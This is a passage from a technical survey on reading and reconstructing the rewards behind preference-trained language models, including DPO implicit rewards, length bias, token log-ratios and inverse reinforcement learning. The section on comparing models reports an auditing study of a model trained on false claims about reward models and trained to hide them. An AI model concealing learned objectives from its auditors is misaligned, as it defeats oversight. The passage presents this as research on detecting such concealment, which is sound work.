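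$$\hat r(x,A) - \hat r(x,B) = \beta\,\big(\Delta U_A - \Delta U_B\big)\cdot h(x)$$

where $\Delta U_A$ is the total change in A's weights since training began. The loss for a pair depends only on the weights of the two tokens in it, so the weights of unseen tokens never change. Both $\Delta U$ terms are zero, and every test pair is a tie.

The explicit model can do better. Its weights $u$ approach the direction that separates preferred responses from rejected ones in the training data by the widest margin, so it eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. That may be all new pairs or very few, depending on how well the representations capture what makes a response preferred.

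The theorem's assumptions are far from real training, which updates the whole network and uses long answers that share many common words. The theorem shows a way implicit rewards can fail, but only experiments can show how much it matters.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues first tried an artificial case. They took prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four answers that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". In every training pair, the preferred answer was the one that agreed. For the test they reworded the answers, so the correct ranking put "My response would be certainly" above "I lean toward nope".

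The implicit and explicit rewards both ranked all the original answers correctly, including those to new prompts. On the reworded answers, the accuracy of the explicit rewards was still 1, while that of the implicit rewards was about 0.02. These are averages over four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and other learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

An accuracy of 0.02 is much worse than guessing, so the implicit rewards had learned something that favored the losing answers. Shared words may be part of the reason. Two of the four original losing answers begin with "My", and so do both of the reworded winning answers. With only eight short training answers, such a coincidence can have a large effect. The test shows how badly an implicit reward can fail, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with ordinary data.

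For a more realistic test, the team used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They trained one set of rewards on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the UltraFeedback test answers and translated them into French and Spanish. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand, and 39 kept the meaning.

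These rewordings are token-level shifts, which change an answer's words but not its meaning. The team also used RewardBench, a public collection of test pairs for reward models, to test domain shifts, which change the subject or task. Average accuracies over the six language models were as follows.

| Training data | Test pairs | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 64.6% | 75.2% |
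| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 57.9% | 68.7% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in French | 61.6% | 64.5% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench math | 73.7% | 51.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.3% | 59.4% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 83.0% | 75.4% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench math | 51.5% | 98.8% |
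| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback | 47.5% | 48.7% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 74.0% | 60.4% |

The explicit reward models did better whenever the wording changed and the subject stayed the same. The gap was largest after training on RewardMATH, when the implicit rewards fell close to chance on math pairs from another source while the explicit models were almost perfect. On the paraphrased chat answers, the explicit model did better in all 18 comparisons (six language models with three training runs each).

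When the test subject differed from the training subject, implicit rewards did as well as explicit ones or better. After training on chat, implicit rewards averaged 72.0% on the math and code tests, against 62.1% for explicit models. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Oddly, implicit rewards trained on chat also did much better on RewardBench's math pairs than those trained on math. Some of these scores probably depend more on the style of the solutions than on their correctness.

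Lin and colleagues got a different result on RewardBench's reasoning section, which also consists of math and code. After training on UltraFeedback, Gemma-2B's explicit reward model scored 83.0% and its implicit reward scored 71.7%. After training on Chatbot Arena votes, the explicit model scored 62.0% and the implicit reward 73.6%. Over the whole benchmark, which also includes chat and safety, the explicit model led by 6 to 7 points after training on UltraFeedback or HH, but the implicit reward led by about 4 points after training on Arena. The advantage under domain shift therefore depends on the details of training, so a reviewer can't count on it.

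The two papers also report different gaps on familiar data. On UltraFeedback, Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points, whereas the earlier paper by Lin and colleagues found gaps from zero to about 3 points. One likely reason is the amount of training data. Lin and colleagues used roughly 100,000 pairs, so fewer of their test answers contained wording that was absent from training.

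On Llama 3.1 8B, explicit reward models kept their advantage over implicit rewards in tests of two simpler explanations for it. The first is that an implicit reward depends partly on unfinished stretches of the answer, which could be misleading, while an explicit model uses only the representation of the finished answer. An explicit model that averaged the representations at every token still did better. The second is that the reference model in the implicit reward causes the gap, but removing it didn't close the gap.

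The team also trained language models to classify answers as good or not, using the probability of the word "Yes" as the score. These models performed about as well on new wording as ordinary explicit reward models, so the advantage doesn't require a layer that outputs a number.

### Is the gap due to writing being harder than checking?

Some researchers have suggested another explanation. It is often easier to check a solution, such as a completed sudoku, than to find one. An explicit reward model only has to check answers, while the network behind an implicit reward is also a language model that writes them. If DPO has to teach both skills, the implicit reward's scores might be less accurate.

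Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, develop a version of this idea to explain why RLHF often produces better models than DPO. They argue that in many tasks a good reward is a simpler function than a good policy. A reward model scores an answer once, when it is complete, while a policy has to choose each token in view of all the ways the answer could continue. The policy's probabilities must therefore reflect the value of every unfinished answer. Even when the two networks are the same size, the simpler function tends to take fewer examples to learn.

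The experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and Pythia, a family of small open language models. Explicit reward models had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs, then implicit rewards without a reference model, then standard DPO rewards. The order was the same when each reward was used to pick the best of many new summaries. An explicit model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging a summary is fairly easy.

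Another round of training on pairs chosen by an explicit reward model normally improved a DPO-trained model, even though the reward model had learned from the same human labels. Two tests removed the difference in difficulty between writing a summary and judging one. When summaries were limited to two words, which are about as easy to write as to judge, the extra round raised the win rate by only about 1 point. It also brought no improvement when the reward counted how many words a summary shared with a particular human-written one. To judge by that standard, a model has to know the human summary, and then it could simply write it.

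Razin and colleagues reply that an implicit reward can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones even when the model can't generate correct ones. The reward depends on how much training changed an answer's probability, and a tiny probability can multiply several times and still be tiny. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if training raises the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With $\delta$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, this factor is about 2.7. A model that started out solving a problem once in a billion attempts would still solve it fewer than three times in a billion.

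They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one becomes very hard as networks grow. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid route and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit reward had an accuracy of 0.993, against 0.980 for the explicit model. The language model behind the implicit reward produced no correct routes when it had to write one for each network, even for the networks it had trained on.

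This refutes the claim that an implicit reward must learn to write good answers before it can recognize them. It is weaker evidence against the claim that an implicit reward needs more examples. The proof shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it as quickly as it finds a good explicit model. Training did find one in the experiment. However, every route consists of the same ten numbers, so the test answers contained no new tokens, and the explanation based on wording also predicts little or no gap there.

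Swamy and colleagues published first, and their paper doesn't address these results. The disagreement is also narrow. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may help explain why RLHF policies are better than DPO policies, and they reject it only as an explanation for the difference in accuracy between the rewards.

Testing very short answers would be a good way to separate the two explanations. If the difficulty of writing causes the gap, it should disappear for answers of one or two words, but if wording causes it, an implicit reward should still fail on short answers made of unseen words. The experiment with two-word summaries doesn't settle this because it measured how good the trained policies were, not how accurately the rewards ranked new words.

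### Tests of released models

Researchers trained rewards specifically for the controlled experiments. Other tests use implicit rewards from publicly released models, whose training differs in more ways.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether rewards favor the style of answer a user wants. Each test item has four answers to the same task and a set of prompts, each written to suit only one of the answers. For example, the right answer is short and formal when the prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, but long and casual when the answer is for a safety workshop for teenagers. The 8-billion-parameter explicit reward model from the open Tulu 3 family ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, against 55.4% for the implicit reward of the DPO-trained model of the same size. The explicit model ranked the right answer first among the four 39.3% of the time, against 31.1% for the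 implicit reward and 25% for guessing.

The implicit rewards did well on consistency. Zhou and Li worded each prompt in three ways and counted how often a model ranked the four answers the same way for all three. The two DPO-trained models did so in 59% and 56% of cases, more often than most of the explicit models. This fits the explanation based on wording, since rephrasing the prompt leaves the tokens of the answers unchanged. However, the DPO-trained models' consistent rankings were often wrong.

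*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much confidence a reward loses when someone alters a pair without changing which answer is better. Confidence here is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the preferred answer. The method divides the average loss across all pairs by the spread of the losses. To test whether chance could explain the result, it randomly flips the signs of the individual losses many times and checks how often the average is at least as large as the original.

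The team audited 26 reward models on chat pairs, applying five changes to prompts, such as typing errors and irrelevant web links, and five to answers, such as synonyms, translation and extra formatting. The two DPO-trained models were near opposite extremes. The 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 DPO was one of four models with no significant loss of confidence under any change. SOLAR-10.7B's confidence fell significantly under all five changes to answers, and it had the largest losses of any model when answers became longer or gained formatting.

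Two models are too few to show how implicit rewards perform in general. A good result is also hard to interpret, because if a reward was close to guessing at the start, its confidence cannot fall much. When no reference model is available, Zang and colleagues score an answer by its probability under the trained model alone, which depends on how common and how long the text is as well as on the effect of preference training.

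Most of the other models were explicit, and many of them were fragile too. Of all 26 models, 20 lost confidence significantly when synonyms replaced key words, and 22 did when the answers appeared in another language. Explicit models therefore still depend on wording, though less than implicit rewards trained on the same data. In an experiment with ten of the reward models, those that lost more confidence in the audit tended to produce worse policies when the training prompts and answers contained similar changes.

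### Scoring text that the policy did not write

These results matter most to a reviewer who wants to score text the policy did not generate, such as hand-written test answers, another model's output or an answer quoted in a complaint. Such text often expresses familiar ideas in unfamiliar words, and implicit rewards did worst compared with explicit reward models on text of that kind.

An implicit reward can be measured correctly and still mislead. If "My response would be certainly" has a low implicit reward, then training made that sentence less probable compared with the alternatives, but the score does not show whether training favoured what the sentence means. In the artificial test, training had favoured agreement in every pair, yet a reviewer who scored only the reworded answers would have concluded that it favoured disagreement.

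A reviewer can check whether wording affects the scores by writing each test answer in several ways. If a flattering answer scores higher than an honest one in every wording, the reviewer has some evidence that training favoured flattery. If the order changes with the wording, the reviewer can conclude little about flattery. However, several wordings can share the same bias, so agreement between them isn't proof. Including answers generated by the policy also helps, since their wording is more likely to resemble its training data.

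A reviewer who has the preference pairs can also train an explicit reward model on them. This takes little compute for small models. Lin and colleagues needed about 36 hours on one A100, a data-centre chip, to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model on roughly 100,000 pairs, and about twice as long for DPO. The new model would probably handle unfamiliar wording better. But it would only give a second estimate of people's preferences, and not a very reliable one. Explicit models ranked only 69% of the paraphrased chat pairs correctly, and they have biases of their own.

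It's uncertain how far these results apply to the largest models, because all the implicit rewards in these experiments came from models with at most 13 billion parameters, far fewer than InstructGPT's largest policy had in 2022. It's also unclear from the results of Lin and colleagues whether the gap shrinks with size. The average gap on unfamiliar data was 3.7 points for Gemma-2B and 1.4 for Gemma-7B, but 3.2 for Mistral-7B, which is about as large as Gemma-7B.

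## Reading a reward from the probabilities of two models

To compute an implicit reward, a reviewer gives the trained policy and the reference model the same prompt and the same finished answer. Neither model has to write anything. Each processes the text once and outputs the probability it would have given to every token of the answer. The reviewer takes the logarithm of the ratio at each token, adds up the results and multiplies by $\beta$:

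$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens.

Reading the reward requires the probabilities that both models assign to an answer, which a chat window showing only text doesn't provide. Most long answers are so improbable that nobody could estimate their probability by counting how often a model produces them, so reviewers who see only outputs have to reconstruct a reward in other ways. Anyone can download an open model's weights and compute the probabilities, but for a closed model the developer has to provide them.

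The reviewer also needs the reference model. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models' scores reflect subtle differences in content rather than style, evaluated four DPO-trained models, each trained on a different preference dataset. Implicit rewards calculated with the reference model ranked 57.5% to 62.1% of pairs correctly. The trained models' probabilities alone ranked only 44.6% to 54.4% correctly, and two of the four did worse than guessing. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes much of the effect of how common a text is. On this benchmark, the implicit rewards also did better than explicit reward models trained on the same data, another exception to the pattern Lin and colleagues found.

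Many models go through several rounds of training, and the log-ratios of the rounds add up. If a developer trains model 0 into model 1 and model 1 into model 2, then

$$\log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_0} = \log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1} + \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}$$

Comparing the final model with the earliest one therefore mixes the effects of both rounds. To examine only the last round, a reviewer needs the version saved just before that round.

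### Why longer answers score higher

Because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, it can depend strongly on an answer's length. Suppose training makes every token of a 100-token answer 2% more probable and every token of a 300-token answer 1% more probable. With $\beta$ at 1, the short answer has an implicit reward of about 2 and the long one about 3, even though the probability of each token rose less in the long answer.

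The score is also biased toward longer text when the policy wrote the text itself. At each position, the average log-ratio over the tokens the policy might choose is the KL divergence from the reference model, which is never negative. So, on average, each extra token raises the score or leaves it unchanged, even if it adds nothing useful to the answer. This doesn't apply to text from other sources.

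Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found this difference in experiments with Pythia 2.8B, reported in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Length explained little or none of the variation in implicit reward among answers in the preference data, but 30% to 46% among answers written by the DPO-trained policies. The preferred summaries in one of their datasets averaged 38 tokens and the rejected ones 35, yet DPO roughly doubled the length of the model's answers.

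The bias matters most when bad answers tend to be long. In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) plotted the log-ratio of 32 solutions to one competition mathematics problem as each solution got longer. The log-ratio tended to rise with the number of tokens in every solution, so longer solutions usually scored higher. Wrong solutions are usually longer than correct ones, so the implicit reward is a poor guide to which solution is right.

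Developers have tried two main corrections. One is to penalize length during training. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation on the policy's own answers in 11 of the 12 settings where Park and colleagues used a penalty. The other is to average the log-ratio over the tokens instead of summing it. *Limite 1B* (2026), on a small language model, uses this average in the DPO loss itself.

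In the example above, averaging moves the short answer to first place. If the developer trained the model with the averaged loss, the average is the score that training used. Standard DPO uses a different score, and the proof that links the implicit reward to people's preferences doesn't apply to the average. A simpler precaution is to compare only answers of about the same length.

### Very improbable tokens

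One-word answers avoid the problem of length. A reviewer can also check all of them at once, because a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To compare models' values, Christian and colleagues asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and looked for the tokens with the highest and lowest log-ratios.

The raw log-ratio gave poor results because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that no model would use to answer the question. Both models give these tokens tiny probabilities, but one model's probability can easily be thousands of times larger than the other's, so meaningless tokens can get the most extreme scores.

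The solution was to multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. If $p$ is a token's probability under the first model and $q$ its probability under the second, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Suppose the first model answers "Courage" 10% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The log-ratio is log 6, or about 1.79, the average probability is 0.35, and their product is about 0.63. The table compares "Courage" with a fragment of computer code that neither model would produce as an answer.

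| Token | First model | Second model | Log-ratio | Mixture-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courage | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.79 | 0.63 |
| Code fragment | 0.000000000001 | 0.0000001 | 11.51 | 0.0000006 |

The weighting emphasizes changes that users would notice, which isn't always what an auditor wants. If training made a dangerous answer a thousand times more probable, from one in a billion to one in a million, the raw log-ratio would be 6.9 but the weighted score would be almost zero. An auditor looking for such answers would have to examine the raw log-ratios and find another way to filter out the meaningless ones.

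### A test with a known answer

To check the method, Christian and colleagues trained a version of Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about the best thing in the world with one of ten words related to authority, including "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". The trained model also gave one of these words in answer to all nine differently worded questions that they had kept out of training.

Christian and colleagues then compared the model with the original Gemma using eight candidate scores. Four of them, including the mixture-weighted log-ratio, ranked all ten words in the top ten, but the raw log-ratio did not. When the prompt format differed from the one in training, the mixture-weighted log-ratio tied for best with a version weighted only by the second model's probability. They preferred the mixture because swapping the two models exactly reverses its ranking.

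This was an easy test because the model went through its 360 training examples 50 times and the ten words came to dominate its answers, which is the kind of change the weighting favours. The model also learned by imitation rather than from preference pairs. The result shows that the score can detect a large change in one-word answers, but not that it can detect the subtler changes that preference training often makes.

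### "Freedom" and "Love"

Christian and colleagues next compared Gemma 2 with Llama 3. For the "greatest thing ever" question, they computed the score that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B, using only the 85,517 tokens that both vocabularies contain. "Freedom" had the highest score. A pair of asterisks, which starts bold text, had the lowest, and "Love" had the second lowest.

They repeated this for every pairing of seven Llama models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with three Gemma models, from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings, and "Love" was always one of the two lowest-scoring tokens. The gap generally grew with the size of either model, so using larger models doesn't seem to remove it.

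The two words belong to a broader pattern. Psychologists distinguish agency, which concerns individual goals such as success and freedom, from communion, which concerns relationships such as love and friendship. When the question was about the best thing, Llama ranked agency words higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. These differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The same pattern appeared in versions of both models that had only been pretrained, so it began before either company trained its model to follow instructions.

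### The same difference in explicit reward models

An explicit reward model starts out as a language model, so it could inherit these values. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 versions of the questions about the best and worst things. For the best thing, the Llama-based models again ranked agency words higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both patterns reversed for the worst thing.

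Both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Results for other values are harder to interpret. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst thing. This may reflect a bias toward the words themselves more than a value placed on authority.

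Different developers had trained these ten models in different ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same preference pairs and settings for both. During training they repeatedly scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer, using the exhaustive token search that an earlier study had introduced for reward models.

With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. Tests with a second dataset used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs. More data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. The choice of dataset made little difference.

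Even that many pairs didn't always close the gap. A reward model based on Qwen, a family of Chinese open models, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one did, and it still differed from the Llama-based one after training on the largest set. Two publicly released reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, also differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had used a method that preserves the language model's ability to write, which may also preserve its values.

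An explicit reward model therefore reflects the language model it was built from as well as the preferences in its training data. If it favours freedom over love, the cause may be the labels or the base model. To find out which, a reviewer would need to train a second reward model on the same preference pairs, starting from a different base model.

### How far the two readings support each other

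The implicit and explicit results agree, which is evidence that the log-ratio measures something real. If the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" were only an artifact of how log-ratios treat rare tokens, it would be unlikely to appear in the explicit scores, which don't use log-ratios.

However, both readings detected a difference that came from pretraining. A reviewer of a DPO-trained model wants to know what preference training added, and the Llama and Gemma comparison doesn't test that. A closer test would be to train a DPO model and an explicit reward model from the same base model on the same pairs, then check whether the two give high scores to the same words.

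The implicit reward and an explicit reward model's score may disagree for a good reason. If a model already preferred "Freedom" to "Love" and DPO left both probabilities unchanged, both words would have an implicit reward of zero. An explicit reward model built from the same language model could still score "Freedom" higher. A reviewer who reads only the implicit reward would miss the preference the model had before DPO, and should also look at the policy's ordinary probabilities.

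The comparison is also limited by its use of one-word answers, since few important questions can be answered in one word. Knowing that a model ranks "Freedom" first does little to predict how it would advise someone whose family disapproves of a new job. Many words consist of several tokens, so Llama's highest-ranked tokens include fragments such as "Lib" and "Wis". The two asterisks also rank high, which shows that formatting can matter as much as content.

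The weighting doesn't work for long answers either. If a 200-token answer has an average token probability of about 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is around $10^{-60}$, so its weighted score is effectively zero. Christian and colleagues point to earlier searches of explicit reward models that found similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens, but those answers are still very short.

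### Comparing two models on ordinary text

Reviewers can avoid one-word questions by comparing the models on text unrelated to the behaviour they are looking for. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran a fine-tuned model and its base model on the first 30 or so tokens of about 1,000 web pages. At each position, they listed the 100 tokens whose logits (the raw scores a model converts into probabilities) had risen most after fine-tuning. They then counted how often each token appeared in the lists. A meaningless rise at one position counts for little unless the same token also rises at many others.

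They tried this on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For an auditing exercise, other researchers had taught the model 52 false claims about what reward models score highly, then trained it not to reveal them. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the claims. "Chocolate", for example, matched the claim that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. For Spanish and multilingual text, the tokens included words for colours, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

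The method needs the logits of both models and a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't need preference data or a guess about what to look for. Its results are only clues. For example, "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, was near the top of the list, but a reader can't tell from the word alone that the claim was about a penalty for one feature of the language.

The difference between two models can also help to produce rare behaviour. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a way to reverse the effect of fine-tuning and continue past the base model. Failures that fine-tuning suppressed should then occur more often, so a reviewer can observe ones that would otherwise be too rare to find.

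### Training on implicit rewards

Training a model on implicit rewards is another way to check whether they contain useful information. Chen and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier, which they call DICE. The table gives the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after each round.

| | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DICE | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Round 1 | 19.0% | 25.1% |
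| Round 2 | 20.7% | 27.6% |
| Round 3 | 14.0% | 20.6% |

Extra training alone doesn't explain the early gains. Another round of DPO on the original pairs raised Zephyr only to 13.4%, and asking the model to grade its own answers from 0 to 5 raised it to 15.4%. With the raw implicit reward, but without a length penalty or any of the original pairs, Zephyr reached only 13.3%. A penalty that cut the average length difference between preferred and rejected answers to 21 characters raised this to 18.9%, but doubling the penalty lowered it to 14.4%.

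Chen and colleagues also compared the rewards on 500 pairs of Zephyr's own answers, with GPT-4o as the judge. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs. An explicit reward model trained on the same preference data agreed on 62.4%, and one trained on 555,000 pairs from other sources agreed on 65.6%. This suggests that implicit rewards work better on the model's own text than on the unfamiliar text in Lin and colleagues' tests. However, the pairs came from DICE's dataset, which paired the answers with the highest and lowest corrected implicit rewards. The comparison probably favours the implicit reward because this selection made the gap in corrected reward as large as possible.

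The gains also depended on how Chen and colleagues used the signal. When they used the implicit reward as the score in ordinary reinforcement learning, Zephyr's length-corrected win rate rose only to 13.3%, and its uncorrected win rate fell from 10.7% to 8.6%. They had not tuned this method much, so better settings might help. The drop in the third round of DICE is a more basic concern, because errors in the implicit reward can build up when a model keeps learning from its own scores.

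Later work uses this signal in other ways. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects preference pairs for training based on the gap between the implicit rewards of the two answers in each pair. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) aims to make the different reward signals within one model agree.

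Yang and colleagues avoid the length problem by using the log-ratio of a single token. They pick a token that the model normally never uses and measure its probability immediately after a finished solution. During training, a program checks whether each solution is correct, and the model learns to make the token's log-ratio, multiplied by 0.1, equal to 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones. The reference model gives the token almost the same probability, about $e^{-23}$, after every solution, so a reviewer can replace the reference model with a constant. After a correct solution, the trained model should give the token a probability of about $e^{-13}$, which is still far too low for it to appear in an answer.

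On 500 mathematics problems, this score correctly judged 88.0% of the solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning correctly judged 76.5% of its own solutions. A developer can give a policy a built-in scorer with little extra computation, but only by training it for that purpose on problems with checkable answers. The score estimates whether a solution is correct, and it can't be used to find out what else training may have favoured.

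## Experiments that reconstruct a reward from a model's behaviour

A reviewer who can't get a model's token probabilities can often still get its answers. Several teams have tested whether answers alone are enough to reconstruct the reward that shaped a model. Most of their experiments share a design:

1. Choose a reward function that can score any text, such as a program that rates toxicity.
2. Train a language model to score well on it.
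3. Put the reward function aside and collect answers to the same prompts from the model before and after training.
4. Fit a new scorer that gives the later answers higher scores than the earlier ones.
5. Compare the new scorer with the original reward function.

These experiments use inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct a reward that is already known, so the result can be checked against the original. Nobody can make that check in a real audit, so the experiments are useful mainly for showing how far to trust a reconstructed reward. No person or AI judge has to compare the answers, because the label on each pair records only which model wrote which answer.

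### Recovering a toxicity score

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied this design to two small Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They made the models less toxic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward.

The recovered reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the base model's hidden representation $h$ of a text $y$, plus a constant:

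$$\hat R(y) = w\cdot h(y) + b$$

Only $w$ and $b$ change during fitting. The loss falls as the non-toxic text in a pair scores further above the toxic one. Its slope is steeper when the toxic text scores higher, by a factor of 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one.

The reward recovered from the 70M model correctly classified 84.2% of 500 sentences labelled as toxic or non-toxic, and the one recovered from the 410M model classified 88.5% correctly. When the PPO training had gone badly, accuracy for the 70M model fell to 50%, no better than guessing. A failed reconstruction can therefore indicate failed training, although a reviewer without known answers to check against couldn't rule out a fault in the reconstruction.

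These accuracies make the task look easier than an audit would be. The researchers always fitted the scorer by contrasting non-toxic sentences with toxic ones, so they supplied the property that an auditor would have to discover. They also tested the scorer by its agreement with toxicity labels, and it could agree with those while differing from the original reward in other ways.

Joselowitz and colleagues saw such differences among their results. They saved a reward after each of 60 passes through the data and compared eight that classified the sentences about equally well. Some mainly gave low scores to toxic sentences, while others mainly gave high scores to harmless ones. The team considers this non-identifiability a strength because a developer can choose whichever version suits the next round of training, but it's a problem for an audit, where the reviewer wants to know which reward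 the developer actually used.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to narrow the set of possible rewards. Their method puts more emphasis on pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and requires a larger gap between the two scores in those pairs. They prove that these extra requirements leave fewer possible rewards. However, multiplying all the reward's weights by a large enough number satisfies any required gap without changing the order of any answers, so the proof mostly rules out small scores rather than wrong rankings. The trained model's answer is also least likely to be better in near ties, so emphasising them can amplify noise. The training results are more encouraging, as a model trained on the recovered reward became almost as non-toxic as one trained on the true reward.

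### A range of possible rewards

Another response to non-identifiability is to report how uncertain the recovered reward is. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights. Before seeing any data, they assume that each weight is probably near zero. Each pair then makes some weights more plausible and others less, according to the Bradley-Terry model:

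$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_i \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta\cdot(\phi(y_i^+)-\phi(y_i^-))\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of weights, $\phi$ gives the features of a text, $y_i^+$ is the trained model's answer, $y_i^-$ is the starting model's answer, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The result is called the posterior. Its average gives each text a score, and its spread shows how much that score varies across plausible rewards. The exact posterior is too hard to calculate, so the team approximates it with a separate bell curve for each weight.

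With a toxicity classifier as the hidden reward, the average score identified the trained model's answer in 75.2% of pairs for Llama 3.2 1B and 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. With a helpfulness reward model, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%. Even a perfect reconstruction would score below 100%, because the trained model sometimes writes the worse answer.

#### What a narrower posterior means

Bou and colleagues split their pairs into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The posterior narrowed every time. They measured its width by the logarithm of the product of the variances, which for Llama 3.2 1B was −196 after inference in a single round and −897 after five rounds. Accuracy hardly changed, at 76.0% and 75.2% respectively.

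The drop of 701 is a total over all the weights. Llama 3.2 1B represents a text with 2,048 numbers, and each has one weight, so the typical variance fell by only about 29%.

Splitting the data into rounds can't by itself explain even this much narrowing. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior after five rounds as after one pass over the same pairs, so the extra narrowing must come from either additional data or the approximation. A narrow posterior can also be centred on the wrong reward. If every non-toxic answer in the data were also short, more pairs of the same kind would make the method more confident without showing whether training had rewarded politeness or brevity.

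#### Planted keywords

To test whether the spread gives a useful warning, the team inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the resulting answers. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen answer to an altered prompt has a higher spread than a randomly chosen answer to an unaltered one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

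| Signal | AUC |
|---|---|
| Toxicity of the answer | 0.55 to 0.58 |
| Average recovered reward | 0.63 to 0.70 |
| Spread of the recovered reward | 0.86 to 0.88 |

The spread also had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data. This correlation is close to automatic, because for a reward of this form, the variance of a text's score is a weighted sum of its squared features, and the distance is a similar sum. Bou and colleagues interpret the correlation as evidence that the method can identify when its scores can't be trusted. The test shows that the spread can detect unusual text, which is useful to a reviewer who is about to rely on a score, but not that it can detect a shortcut in ordinary text, such as a reward for length.

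### Telling two models' answers apart

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct a reward by training a network to recognize which answers the trained model wrote. For each prompt, the network sees one answer from the trained model and four from the starting model. It scores all five, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp R(x,y_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp R(x,y_j)}$$

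The loss is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability given to the answer that the trained model wrote. If all five scores are equal, that answer gets a probability of 20% and the loss is 1.61. If its score is 2 higher than each of the others, its probability is 65% and the loss is 0.43.

Bayes' theorem shows which scores the network should learn. If the trained model wrote answer $y_i$ and the starting model wrote the rest, the probability of this set of answers is $\pi(y_i\mid x)$ times the starting model's probability for each of the others. Dividing by the starting model's probability for all five, which is the same whatever $i$ is, leaves a simple ratio. The correct probabilities are therefore

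$$P(i) = \frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_j \pi(y_j\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)}$$

The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these, which requires

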